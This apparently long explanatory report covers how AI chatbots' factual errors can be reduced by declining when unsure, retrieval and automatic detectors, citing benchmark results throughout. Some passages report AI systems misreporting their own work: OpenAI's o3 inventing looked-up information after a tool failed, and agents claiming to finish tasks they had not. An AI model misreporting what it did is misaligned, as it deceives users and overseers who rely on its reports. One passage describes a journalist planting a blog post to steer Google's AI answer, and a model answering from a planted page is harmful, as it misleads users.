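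An operator can also ask for caution without giving a number. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) compared a plain instruction to say "I don't know" when uncertain with a longer prompt of their own. The longer prompt instructs the model to state its confidence, lists the points for each outcome and adds five principles, such as not making assumptions without evidence. The questions came from PopQA, a set with many obscure subjects. The results for GPT-5 mini, converted to rates per 100 questions, were as follows.

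| Instruction | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45 | 52 | 3 |
| Say "I don't know" when uncertain | 23 | 6 | 71 |
| I-CALM prompt | 36 | 20 | 44 |

The plain instruction stopped most of the errors but lost about half of the correct answers. The I-CALM prompt kept more correct answers but let through three times as many errors. It offered +1 point for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and +0.4 for declining, so answering was better than declining only when the chance of being right was above 70%. Under this scoring, declining every question would average 0.40 points per question. GPT-5 mini averaged about 0.34 with the I-CALM prompt, and its responses under the plain instruction would have averaged about 0.45.

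A plain instruction to decline when unsure is not a safe choice, because its effect varies between models. With similar wording, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite still answered 70% of the questions, while Llama-3-8B answered 0.2%. An operator who changes models has to test the instruction again.

### Applying the threshold outside the model

An operator can have separate software apply the rule instead of relying on the model to follow it. The software gets a confidence score for each draft answer, for instance from one of the detectors described in the section on automatic checks, and shows the answer only if the score is above *t*.

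Moon tried this by asking each model whether its own answer was correct and using the probability it gave to "yes" as a confidence score. Such scores need correcting before use. If answers with a score of 90% are right only 60% of the time, the software should treat 90% as 60%. To make that correction, someone has to grade answers to questions like those the system will face.

After this correction, the models answered 46% of questions at a threshold of 0.5, 17% at 0.75 and 4% at 0.9. With the "I abstain" instruction, they answered only 7%, and the filter scored clearly better at 0.5. At 0.75, the filter and the instruction did not clearly differ.

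The correction did not transfer well to other questions. When Moon fitted it on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and applied it to PopQA at 0.75, the system answered 29% of questions and did worse than if it had declined them all. Presumably a high score means less on an obscure subject than on a familiar one. When fitted on PopQA and applied to TriviaQA, the filter was too cautious but still beat the "I abstain" instruction at 0.5. An operator could run into the first problem whenever users' questions change, as they do when an election begins.

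The grading effort can be modest. For one model, 100 graded questions were too few to do better than declining everything at 0.75, but 200 were enough, and 2,540 improved the result only slightly.

Terven and colleagues went further and trained a separate component, a selector, to predict which answers from the model Qwen3-14B were correct. They compared it with a filter based on the model's own corrected scores, averaging results over thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85. On TriviaQA, the selector answered 30.9% of questions and the filter 20.2%. Of those answers, 14.5% were wrong with the selector and 23.0% with the filter. Per 100 questions, the selector therefore gave about 26 correct answers instead of 16, but about the same number of wrong ones, between four and five. On another set of questions, NQ-Open, both the selector and the filter scored worse than declining every question would have.

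### Training the model to decline

Developers can also train a model to decide when to decline. Terven and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and becomes more likely to give those that score well. Correct answers earned points, errors lost points and declining scored zero. They found no consistent gain, though each of their 12 runs used only 504 questions, far fewer than a large developer would use.

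Moon trained the open model OLMo 3 7B on examples with stated thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9. At 0.5, the trained model answered 31% of questions. It should have answered more at 0.3, a threshold not used in its training, but it answered only 17%. A version trained on four thresholds did better, answering 64% at 0.3, 27% at 0.5 and 5% at 0.75.

Both versions were fragile. When Moon put "Keep your reply to a few words" before the question, the share of questions answered at the 0.75 threshold rose above 90%. Users often make requests like that, so an operator would have to test a model trained to be cautious with many ordinary phrasings. The method worked better on Qwen2.5-7B, which scored higher at the unseen 0.75 threshold than it would have by declining every question.

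Some evidence suggests that models contain useful information that their answers don't reflect. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examined the internal activity of ten open models on answerable and unanswerable questions, such as a question about a text that lacks the needed fact. It compared each model's leaning towards answering with its leaning towards declining, just before the first word of the reply. This comparison separated the two kinds of question fairly well, but the models still leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable ones on average.

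The researchers traced the decision to answer or decline to a small group of components. Those that promote answering act early in the computation, while those that promote declining act later and are often too weak to reverse the result. A small classifier trained on the activity of these components made the right decision 12.2 percentage points more often than the model did. Using it requires access to the model's internals, which a company building on someone else's chatbot usually lacks. The classifier also targets questions that nobody could answer from the available information, whereas a question about a registration deadline has a right answer, even if the model gets it wrong.

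### Reading the hallucination rate in AA-Omniscience

The best-known current measure of this behaviour comes from *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a set of 3,000 difficult factual questions from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. Models answer the questions without web search. The "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of responses that were wrong, partly right or declined. It is easily mistaken for the share of all questions that a model gets wrong.

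In April 2026, Artificial Analysis listed GPT-5.5 with an accuracy of 57%. The website Live in the Future gives its hallucination rate as 86%. That rate applies only to the 43% of questions that the model did not answer correctly, so it answered about 37% of all questions wrongly. Live in the Future divided 86 by 57 and concluded that the model gives 1.51 confident wrong answers for every correct one, but the correct ratio is 37 to 57, or about 0.65.

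Claude Fable 5.2 currently has the highest accuracy, 79%, and the highest net score, 67. The net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so Fable got about 12% of the questions wrong. Its hallucination rate, the share of questions it did not get right that it answered wrongly, is therefore about 57% (12 out of 21). Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest listed hallucination rate, 4%, so it answered at most 4% of all questions wrongly, but it also gave fewer correct answers than Fable. Its net score is no higher than 64, the lowest score among the three Fable settings at the top of the ranking, so its accuracy can't be much above 65%.

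Which of the two is better depends on how serious an error is. Fable is better if errors carry no penalty, because it is more accurate. With a penalty of 3 per error, Fable would score about 79 − 3 × 12 = 43, and Carbon would score higher even if it got only half of the questions right.

The hallucination rate is a poor measure on its own because it can rise when a model learns more answers and makes no more errors. Suppose a model gets 60 questions right and 20 wrong and declines 20. Its rate is 50%, because it answered 20 of the 40 questions it didn't get right. If it then learns the answers to ten of the questions it used to decline, it still makes 20 errors, but its rate rises to 67%. Conversely, a model that declined everything would have a rate of zero. In June 2026, MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate, 1%, according to Artificial Analysis. This very small model probably declined almost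 everything.

Even so, the measure changes the incentive that Kalai and colleagues criticised. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* gives accuracy on these questions a 10% weight in the company's main index of model ability, and avoiding hallucination another 5%. If the model with 60 correct answers guessed at the 20 questions it had declined and got six right, its accuracy would rise to 66%, but its hallucination rate would rise to 100%, and its combined points from the two components would fall from 8.5 to 6.6.

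Models have improved a good deal on this test. In November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that even the best models had net scores only slightly above zero. The lowest hallucination rate on its April 2026 list was 17%. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that replacing some of the questions in October lowered scores by two points on average, so easier questions don't explain the rise.

### What declining costs

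In the same *Nature* study, Kalai and colleagues had each of the four models answer every SimpleQA question twice and then judge whether its two answers agreed. If they disagreed, the system declined to answer. The published scores imply the following shares of all questions.

| Model | Correct, before and after | Wrong, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% |
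| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% |

The remaining errors were ones the model made twice. No threshold removes an error the model makes with high confidence, such as a common misconception. Moon's results show the same limit. With the "I abstain" line and a threshold of 0.9, the models answered only 8% of the questions, and about a fifth of those answers were still wrong.

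Users may also prefer a chatbot that always answers. Kalai and colleagues write that lower accuracy "impedes adoption" of methods that reduce hallucination, but they measured test scores, not what users choose. In NewsGuard's tests, chatbots stopped declining altogether. A user who gets "I don't know" may ask a less careful chatbot and get a wrong answer there. Declining only when unsure at least annoys fewer people than refusing whole topics, which a later section covers.

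On SimpleQA, the answer-twice method and GPT-5-mini's trained caution stopped between a third and three quarters of the errors, and lost between 8% and 27% of the correct answers. At the same rates, the hypothetical service would stop roughly 17,000 to 36,000 of its 50,000 daily errors and lose about 77,000 to 250,000 correct answers. It would lose at least four correct answers for each error stopped, so declining would be worthwhile only where an error does more than four times as much harm as a correct answer does good, which corresponds to a threshold of about 0.8. The real loss would probably be smaller, because SimpleQA is hard and a model's two answers to an easy question should seldom disagree.

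Adding an instruction takes almost no extra computation, while answering twice and comparing the answers takes three model calls instead of one. There is strong evidence that systems can avoid errors by declining when the questions are short and factual with a single right answer. The evidence for everyday use is weak because none of these experiments used questions from a live product or tracked what people did after a refusal.

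## Basing answers on retrieved sources

Declining to answer leaves the user without the missing fact, whereas retrieval is meant to supply it. Software fetches documents, usually by web search, and adds them to the model's input before it writes. If the input includes the right election office's current page, the model doesn't need to have memorised the registration deadline. The system still has to find that page and read it correctly, and it can make errors at either step.

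### Where each step can fail

The system first decides whether to search and turns the user's question into one or more queries. For the Michigan voter, a query that omits the year may return pages about the last election. The search tool can also fail. OpenAI simulated this by disabling a browsing tool or making it return error codes, then counted the replies that misrepresented what had happened, for example by inventing the information the model should have looked up. Its older model o3 misrepresented what had happened in 61% of cases. The rate was 11% for gpt-5-thinking, which was trained with rewards for admitting when it could not complete a task.

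Next, a search engine ranks the matching pages and the system selects a few of them. The Star's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, a reprint of an April 2026 New York Times article, gives an example. When asked when Bob Marley's home became a museum, Google's AI Overview answered 1987. The museum opened on May 11, 1986, as a Jamaican newspaper reported the next day. The overview linked to three pages: a Facebook post by Marley's daughter that gave no opening date, a travel blog with inexact information, and a Wikipedia page that gave both 1986 and 1987. The system would probably have answered correctly if it had selected the newspaper report.

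The model then writes an answer from the selected text, and it can misread an accurate page. Asked when the cellist Yo-Yo Ma entered the Classical Music Hall of Fame, Google's system linked to the organisation's site, which lists Ma among 165 inductees, but answered that there was no record of his induction. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* reports that the system also found the right tourism website for a question about the river west of Goldsboro, North Carolina, but named the Neuse River instead of the Little River.

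Finally, the system attaches citations. A model can state a fact it learned in training and link to a page on the same subject that doesn't contain the fact. The answer may be true, but a reader who follows the link can't confirm it there.

### The Oumi test of Google's AI Overviews

The Marley and Ma errors and the nine-in-ten accuracy figure mentioned earlier come from a test that the AI startup Oumi ran for The New York Times. Oumi put the 4,326 SimpleQA questions to Google Search in October 2025, when Gemini 2 answered the most complex questions, and again in February 2026, after Google moved to Gemini 3. It graded each answer for accuracy and checked whether the linked pages fully supported it. The last three rows of the table are calculated from the first two and cover all answers.

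| | October 2025 (Gemini 2) | February 2026 (Gemini 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that were correct | 85% | 91% |
| Correct answers that were ungrounded | 37% | 56% |
| All answers: correct and grounded | 54% | 40% |
| All answers: correct but ungrounded | 31% | 51% |
| All answers: wrong | 15% | 9% |

Errors fell by two fifths, but the share of answers that were both correct and verifiable from the links also fell, from 54% to 40%. One possible reason is that Gemini 3 knows more and relies less on the pages it finds. It may also write longer answers, which contain more claims for the links to support.

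Google objected that SimpleQA contains incorrect information and doesn't reflect what people search for. Wrong reference answers can inflate the error rate, because correct replies are then counted as errors. The Decoder points out that the questions are also unusually hard, because OpenAI kept only those that at least one AI model had failed. Ordinary searches should therefore go wrong less than 9% of the time. Neither objection explains the change between the rounds, since the questions were the same.

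Oumi's grader was also an AI model, called HallOumi, and it makes mistakes. If its detection rate *d* and false-alarm rate *f* were the same in both rounds, the correction formula from the section on measurement gives

(measured change) = (*d* − *f*) × (true change).

Since *d* − *f* is at most 1, the true changes were at least as large as the measured ones. But the grader's error rates may have differed between rounds, for instance if Gemini 3's answers were longer and harder to check.

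The article's most alarming figure, tens of millions of wrong answers an hour, is much less reliable. Google handles more than 5 trillion searches a year, or about 570 million an hour, and 9% of that is about 51 million. This calculation assumes that every search produces an AI Overview and is as hard as a SimpleQA question.

Poor sources explain only part of the errors. Facebook was the second most cited site in the test and Reddit was the fourth. But Google's system cited Facebook in only 7% of its wrong answers, compared with 5% of its correct ones, so blocking Facebook could have prevented at most about 7% of the errors.

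The test did not include Gemini without search, but other figures allow a rough comparison. Google found that Gemini 3 on its own gave incorrect information 28% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro started from the same error rate in the answer-twice experiment by Kalai and colleagues, where declining to answer some questions cut errors to 9% but also lost some correct answers. AI Overviews got 91% of answers right and 9% wrong, so search seems to have removed as many errors as declining did while also adding correct answers. According to The Decoder, Google was probably running a weaker version of Gemini 3 in its search engine, in which case search helped even more.

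### The same model with and without search

A cleaner test is to run one model on the same questions with search on and off. OpenAI did this with two public sets of prompts when it released GPT-5. LongFact's prompts call for detailed answers about concepts or about objects such as people and places, and FActScore's call for biographies of notable people. OpenAI used its o3 model to list the factual claims in each answer and check them on the web in batches of ten. It reported the rates of wrong claims in two charts, *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)* and *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*.

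| Prompts | gpt-5-thinking, search off → on | o3, search off → on |
|---|---|---|
| LongFact, concepts | 1.1% → 0.7% | 5.9% → 4.5% |
| LongFact, objects | 1.4% → 0.8% | 7.9% → 5.1% |
| FActScore, biographies | 3.7% → 1.0% | 24.2% → 5.7% |

Search removed about three quarters of the wrong claims in biographies but only a quarter to two fifths of those in explanations of concepts. This fits Kalai and colleagues' account of errors, since biographies contain many dates and job titles that are rare in the training text but easy to look up. The choice of model mattered more than search did, as gpt-5-thinking without search made fewer errors than o3 with search on all three sets.

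These are easy conditions for retrieval, because notable people have good web pages about them. *HalluHard* (2026) sets harder questions in four fields: legal cases, research questions, medical guidelines and coding. An AI model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions. The tested model has to cite a source for its factual claims, except in coding. Software then searches for each cited source, reads its full text where possible, and marks a claim as hallucinated if the source doesn't exist or doesn't support the claim. In coding, the software marks a whole reply as hallucinated if it contains an invented import, installation step or function call.

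| Field | Claude Opus 4.5, search off → on | GPT-5.2 Thinking, search off → on |
|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 44.8% → 33.0% | 33.5% → 35.6% |
| Research questions | 84.0% → 29.6% | 75.3% → 52.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 85.6% → 29.2% | 74.0% → 48.8% |
| Coding | 25.7% → 29.0% | 32.2% → 15.8% |
| Average | 60.0% → 30.2% | 53.8% → 38.2% |

Many of the claims that failed without search may have been true. A model that states a correct medical fact from memory but misremembers the title of the guideline it cites still fails. The figures therefore measure whether a reader could rely on the citations, and they can't be compared with OpenAI's rates of false claims.

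On average, search halved the rate for Claude and cut it by about 30% for GPT-5.2. The rate rose slightly, though, for GPT-5.2 on legal cases and for Claude on coding. These increases could be due to chance, since each rate is based on at most 1,500 claims or 600 replies, but they give no sign that search helped. On legal cases, extra reasoning helped GPT-5.2 more than search did. Its rate was 25.7% at its highest reasoning setting without search.

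Those legal and medical results are for general-purpose chatbots. Vendors of specialised tools for lawyers and doctors usually restrict the search to a collection of judgments or guidelines, which should reduce errors in finding sources. Restricting the search would not by itself prevent the model from misreading a judgment it has found.

For the research questions, *HalluHard* separates citations to sources that don't exist from claims that the cited source doesn't support. The second kind of error, misreading a source, is the larger problem.

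| Model | Source does not exist, search off → on | Source does not support the claim, search off → on |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% → 7.0% | 83.9% → 29.5% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 28.1% → 6.4% | 73.8% → 51.6% |

Search removed about four fifths of the invented references but was less effective against unsupported claims, especially for GPT-5.2, where half of the claims still went beyond their source. One reason is that many papers are available mainly as PDF files, which the models could not open from the search results, so they probably had little more than a title and a summary to work from. Claude cited encyclopedias more often and GPT-5.2 cited more research papers, which the researchers think explains much of the gap between them. Claude's lower rate of unsupported claims may partly reflect a choice of pages that are easier to read, and encyclopedias aren't always the best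 source for details such as drug doses.

Errors also carry over within a conversation. Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a model's first reply reappeared in later replies, because the model's input includes its earlier replies. An operator could reduce this by having the system fetch its sources again before each reply.

The judging software's decisions about whether a source supported a claim matched people's decisions 87.9% of the time, compared with 92.5% between two people. That check covered only ten replies containing about 120 claims, all in the research field. Grading errors can't easily explain the differences of 20 points or more between search on and search off, but the exact rates are less certain. Both models have since been replaced.

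### Choosing the sources in advance

An operator can also replace open web search with documents that people have selected. Stanford University's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes a test of this by Matthew DeVerna and colleagues. They gave 15 models more than 6,000 political claims that PolitiFact, an American fact-checking site, had rated over 18 years. Each model had to predict PolitiFact's rating on a six-step scale from "True" to "Pants on Fire".

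The researchers scored the models by macro F1. For each rating, F1 combines precision *P*, the share of the model's uses of that rating that are right, with recall *R*, the share of the claims with that rating that the model finds:

*F*1 = 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*).

Macro F1 averages the F1 scores for the six ratings, so rare ratings count as much as common ones, and a perfect score is 1. Answering from memory, the models scored between about 0.1 and 0.3. Those scores look worse than they are, because a model that answers "Mostly True" when PolitiFact chose "True" gets no credit.

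Additional reasoning raised the score by only 0.06 on average. Web search helped OpenAI's models moderately, but Google's models rarely found relevant sources. The researchers then built a database of summaries of PolitiFact's articles and gave each model the summaries closest to the claim. This raised the best score from 0.27 to 0.90 and improved scores by 233% on average.

This task is much easier than it looks because the database contained PolitiFact's own work on the claims the models had to rate. A summary of a fact-check normally makes the verdict clear, so the models mostly had to find the right summary and repeat its conclusion. The result shows how well retrieval can work when the collection already contains the answer, but not that a model can reach the verdict itself from good evidence.

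The researchers conclude that poor access to the right information limits the models more than poor reasoning about it. *HalluHard* suggests the opposite, because the models it tested often cited a real and relevant paper but misreported it. The length and form of the documents probably explain the difference. A research paper or court judgment is much easier to misread than a short summary written to settle one claim. A specialised legal tool has a curated collection, but its documents are more like those in *HalluHard* than PolitiFact's summaries.

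Selecting sources for their general reputation is not enough to ensure accurate answers. The searching models did poorly even though NewsGuard rated nearly 99% of their cited sources as generally credible. A page from a credible news site doesn't help if it is about a different claim. The sources also leaned to the political left, even when PolitiFact was excluded, which an operator would have to consider before using such a system on political questions.

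Curation suits narrow subjects where one body has the authoritative answer. For voter registration deadlines, an operator could store the current page from each election office and let the model answer only from those pages. Someone would have to update the collection whenever a rule changed. A general chatbot would need the same work on every subject its users might raise, including those on which good sources disagree.

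### Whether the citations hold up

In an early test of citations, published in March 2025, Columbia's Tow Center gave eight AI search tools extracts from news articles and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. The tools answered more than 60% of the 1,600 queries incorrectly. Later models invent far fewer sources, judging by a rate of 6% to 7% on *HalluHard*'s research questions, although that is a different task.

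Later tests have mostly checked whether the linked page supports the answer. Oumi found that 56% of correct AI Overviews were ungrounded, while Petrova reported that about one in nine claims in AI Overviews lacked support. These figures may be closer than they look, because Oumi counted whole answers and Petrova counted individual claims. If an answer makes seven claims and each has a one-in-nine chance of lacking support, the chance that at least one lacks support is 1 − (8/9)⁷, or 56%. The number of claims per answer is unknown, and unsupported claims probably cluster in certain answers, so this calculation shows only that the figures are compatible.

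How much a missing source matters to a reader depends on which claim lacks support. If a user asks for a museum's opening date, a missing source for the size of its garden is harmless as long as the link confirms the date. Neither figure separates the fact the user asked about from background detail. Citations also protect only readers who open them, and a later section covers how many do. An operator can have software compare each claim with its source before the answer appears, as the next section describes.

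### Breaking news and thinly covered subjects

Retrieval depends on someone having published the right answer where the search engine can find it. In the first hours of a news event, few pages exist, some are wrong, and correct ones can go out of date within hours. Older pages that describe the world before the event far outnumber the new ones. The BBC/EBU audit found this pattern in answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake, one of the questions the assistants handled worst. DeVerna and colleagues warn that their results may not hold for breaking news, because most of the claims they used were old enough to have a settled verdict.

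A system can give an outdated answer even when current sources are available. In late 2025, a data analyst in Toronto asked Google when the wrestler Hulk Hogan had died. The AI Overview replied that there were "no credible reports" of his death, directly above a Daily Mail headline about his death. Hogan had died that July, so reports had been available for months. More news coverage would not have helped, because the system either did not pass the reports to the model or let the model's stored knowledge, in which Hogan was alive, override them.

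A single page can determine the answer on a subject that hardly anyone writes about. Thomas Germain, a BBC podcast host, published a blog post that placed him first in an invented hot-dog-eating championship. A day later, Google listed him first among technology journalists known for competitive eating and cited the championship. Germain meant to fool the system, but the result did not depend on his intention, as with the fictitious Texas oil company. Google called most such examples "unrealistic searches that people wouldn't actually do". That is a fair description of the hot-dog search, but people do ask about small companies and local officials, which may also be covered by only one or two pages.

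Models are also poor at recognising these subjects as risky. In a separate test, *HalluHard* asked about invented artworks and papers, and about real but obscure ones, such as works by little-known artists in local galleries and papers with fewer than 50 citations. The models often declined to answer about the invented items but tended to guess about the obscure ones. The researchers suggest that obscure items leave enough of a trace in the training text to prompt a guess. A system that searches only when the model seems unsure could therefore fail to search on the questions that most need it.

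### The effect on a million answers

In OpenAI's comparisons, search removed about 24% to 76% of wrong claims. If the hypothetical service now answers from memory and errors in whole answers fall in the same proportion, search would prevent about 12,000 to 38,000 of its 50,000 daily errors. Search would help most with well-documented names and dates. The gain would be much smaller if the service already used search when its 5% error rate was measured, as most large chatbots today would.

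Retrieval doesn't withhold any answers, so coverage stays at 100%. But it can turn a correct answer into a wrong one when the model relies on a bad page, and the published rates show only the net effect. The main drawbacks are delay and expense. *HalluHard*'s judging software ran up to five rounds of searches per claim, at about $0.11 for ten replies. A service that searched that heavily while answering a million questions a day would pay about $11,000 a day for searches, plus the cost of the model reading the results. A curated collection adds the wages of the people who maintain it.

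The evidence that search reduces errors is fairly strong, because OpenAI and *HalluHard* both compared the same models with and without search. The evidence is weaker for everyday use, since both relied on AI graders and prepared questions. Newer systems seldom invent a source when they can search, but in the most recent Oumi test, more than half of the correct answers still included claims that the cited pages did not support.

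## Checking an answer automatically before the user sees it

Even when a model uses search, its draft answer can contain false claims or claims that its sources don't support. Software can check for these before the user sees the answer. It can ask the model the same question again, read the model's internal activity, compare the draft with the retrieved pages, or have a second model look the claims up. The check usually produces a risk score, and the operator sets the threshold above which the software flags an answer or sentence.

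Researchers often rate such detectors by AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen correct one. Random scores give 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1.

### Agreement across repeated answers

A model that is guessing often gives a different answer each time. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, turned this into a check. The software needs only the user's question. It has the model answer several times (ten in their main experiments) and groups the answers by meaning. Two answers belong in the same group if each implies the other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer to a question about the capital of France. If *p* is the share of answers in a group, the semantic entropy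 is

−Σ *p* ln *p*,

summed over the groups. It is zero when all the answers agree and rises as they spread out.

Suppose the model answers the Michigan voter's question ten times, giving one date nine times and another date once. The semantic entropy is −(0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1), or about 0.33. If the ten answers split evenly across five dates, each date has a share of 0.2, and the semantic entropy is −5 × 0.2 ln 0.2, or about 1.61. With a threshold of 1, the software would pass the answer in the first case and flag it in the second. This version only counts answers, while the standard version also uses the probabilities the model gave to its words. The two performed about equally well.

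Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.69 to 0.70 for three alternatives. The grouping step can cause false alarms. A model asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The software treated these answers as having different meanings and flagged a correct answer.

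Long answers take more work to check, because two biographies of the same person may simply cover different facts. Farquhar and colleagues split each biography into claims, had a model write questions that each claim would answer, and collected three new answers to each question. A biography with seven claims would need at least 21 new answers.

Semantic entropy has done less well in later tests. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 detectors under the same conditions on four open models. On question answering, semantic entropy scored 0.59 to 0.66, though with five repeated answers instead of ten. Perplexity, which measures how improbable the words of an answer were according to the model's own predictions, scored 0.67 to 0.76 without any repeated answers. Agreement between repeated answers may be more useful when combined with other evidence. In *BEACON* (2026), semantic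 entropy scored 0.60 alone, but a detector that combined it with 30 other measurements scored 0.82.

### Probes that read the model's internal states

As a model writes, it represents each word or piece of a word as a long list of numbers, which make up the model's internal state. A probe is a small classifier that takes these numbers and estimates the probability that the text is wrong. The simplest kind multiplies each number by a weight, adds the results and converts the total to a value between 0 and 1. Learning the weights requires many examples labelled as true or false.

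In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to flag invented names, dates and citations as the model writes them. Claude 4 Sonnet, with web search, labelled the training examples. On long answers from Llama 3.3 70B, the simplest probe had an AUROC of 0.87, and a version that also slightly modified the model reached 0.90. At a false-alarm rate of 10%, the better probe caught 72% of the invented items, compared with 39% for semantic entropy. On medical questions unlike those in the probe's training, the figures were 71% and 26%.

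The simplest probe adds almost no delay because it uses numbers the model has already computed. A company without access to a chatbot's internals could run the chatbot's draft through an open model and probe that model instead. When Obeso and colleagues tried this with five open models, AUROC was typically only 0.02 to 0.04 lower than when they probed the model that wrote the text. The probes did worse on text from larger models, so they may do worse still on drafts from the best commercial models.

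These probes detect invented details, so they can miss a false connection between real ones, such as a real prize credited to a real scientist who never won it. Obeso and colleagues consider them too unreliable for production. When they used the probes to stop doubtful answers on SimpleQA, reducing errors meaningfully also blocked about half of the correct answers.

Some published scores for detectors are also misleading. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) found that four of six common test sets put both the correct and the false answer in the model's input. On one of these sets, a simple comparison of wording scored 0.98 without using the model. On HaluBench, a set without this flaw, two probes trained on labelled examples reached about 0.91, while methods that used no labels did little better than chance.

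On RAGTruth, a set of answers based on retrieved documents, all 22 methods that Hussain and Kantarcioglu tested scored between 0.43 and 0.57. Li and colleagues got 0.70 to 0.78 on the same set with SAPLMA, one of the two probes that did well on HaluBench. Li and colleagues used labels from GPT-4o mini, whereas Hussain and Kantarcioglu used labels from human experts, which may explain part of the difference. Until someone resolves the discrepancy, an operator whose system relies on search can't assume that a probe will work.

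### Errors that the model repeats

If a model gives the same wrong date ten times, all ten answers fall into one group, so the semantic entropy is zero, which is the best possible score. Farquhar acknowledged this limitation when the University of Oxford (2024) announced the method: "If an LLM makes consistent mistakes, this new method won't catch that." Common misconceptions and outdated facts are likely to produce such errors.

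In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested detectors separately on self-consistent errors, where 15 further answers all had the same meaning as the first, and on errors where the meaning varied. The table gives the AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B on TriviaQA.

| Check | Errors that vary | Errors that repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.92 | 0.52 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.80 | 0.68 |
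| Probe | 0.93 | 0.79 |
| Probe combined with a probe on a second model | 0.95 | 0.85 |

Semantic entropy was the best training-free method for detecting errors that vary, but it was barely better than chance at detecting errors that repeat. *The Detectability Gap* (2026) reports that repeated errors are also harder to detect in diffusion language models, which refine a whole draft in steps instead of writing it word by word.

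The problem may grow as models improve. Across nine models from two families, Tan and colleagues found that larger models made far fewer varying errors but about as many repeated ones, or slightly more. The results in *DECK* (Chauhan, 2026) fit this pattern. On TriviaQA, the best check of each type scored 0.79 to 0.84 for the small model Llama 3 8B, but 0.63 to 0.68 for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

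A second model can help because it often makes different mistakes. Llama 3.1 70B repeated the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5 14B repeated an error. Chauhan argues that when a model repeats an error and gives it a high probability, only an independently trained judge model can detect it. In practice, such a judge may not detect much. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.65 when judging GPT-4o's TriviaQA answers, about the same as the best agreement check.

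None of these checks worked on questions that have no answer. The three models in Chauhan's study invented answers to between 88% and 93% of these questions, and the best check of each type scored between 0.48 and 0.59. Chauhan recommends that the system refuse such questions or use retrieval before any scoring, but it would first have to recognise them.

### Comparing each claim with the source

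A source-comparison check tests only whether the retrieved passages support the draft answer, so it misses errors in the passages themselves. The software splits the draft into claims or sentences, and a model trained to judge whether one text supports another compares each of them with the passages. The check then lists the unsupported claims. It can catch an error that the drafting model repeats each time it answers, because it doesn't depend on how consistent that model's answers are.

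*HalluDetect* (2025) tested two ready-made checkers of this kind, HHEM 2.1 and LettuceDetect, and a purpose-built checker on a legal chatbot. People judged which statements were hallucinations.

| Checker | Hallucinations caught | Flags that were right |
|---|---|---|
| HHEM 2.1 | 98% | 28% |
| LettuceDetect | 97% | 31% |
| HalluDetect with Llama 3.1 | 81% | 55% |
| HalluDetect with GPT-4o mini | 94% | 54% |

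The ready-made checkers caught nearly every error, but about seven in ten of their flags were wrong. They often flagged suggestions, questions and common-sense remarks, such as saying that a doctor should have given the correct medicine. These don't appear in any source, but readers wouldn't need a source for them. HalluDetect avoided many of these false alarms, but it used about 2.5 times as many tokens (words or pieces of words) as the chatbot.

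### A second model that looks the claims up

If the draft has no sources, or its sources may be poor, a second model can search for evidence itself. It extracts the claims from the draft, writes search queries, reads the results and judges each claim. The software can then show each verdict with the evidence.

Obeso and colleagues relied on Claude 4 Sonnet to label their training data, so they tested how well it detected factual errors. They planted 904 errors in paraphrased Wikipedia passages. With web search, Claude caught 81% of them and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged details. This test was easy because the correct facts were on Wikipedia. On 50 details from real model answers, Claude's labels matched a person's 84% of the time.

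The main drawbacks are delay and cost. A single sentence can contain tens of claims, each needing several searches and model calls, so Obeso and colleagues consider this method unsuitable for checking text as the model writes it. At *HalluHard*'s prices from the previous section, searches alone would cost the hypothetical service about $11,000 a day.

Checking an answer without running searches uses fewer resources but can be much less effective. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) studied AI agents that reported finishing a task when they had not. Each detector flagged the 10% of runs it ranked as most suspicious. The best judge model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, caught 13% of the false reports. A small classifier that relied mainly on which words appeared in the run's record caught 72% and was about 3,300 times faster.

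### Why most flags can be false alarms

Like the grader in the section on measurement, a detector with good rates can still raise mostly false alarms. With error rate *p*, detection rate *d* and false-alarm rate *f* as before, the share of flags that are right is

*pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

Suppose a detector catches 80% of wrong answers and mistakenly flags 10% of correct ones. Of the hypothetical service's million daily answers, it flags 40,000 of the 50,000 wrong ones and 95,000 of the 950,000 correct ones. Only about 30% of the 135,000 flagged answers are actually wrong.

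When the model makes fewer errors, a smaller share of the detector's flags are right. If only 1% of answers were wrong, the same detector would flag 8,000 wrong answers and 99,000 correct ones, so about 7% of its flags would be right. AUROC doesn't reflect this, because it doesn't depend on how common errors are. At the original 5% error rate, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 4% for half of the flags to be right.

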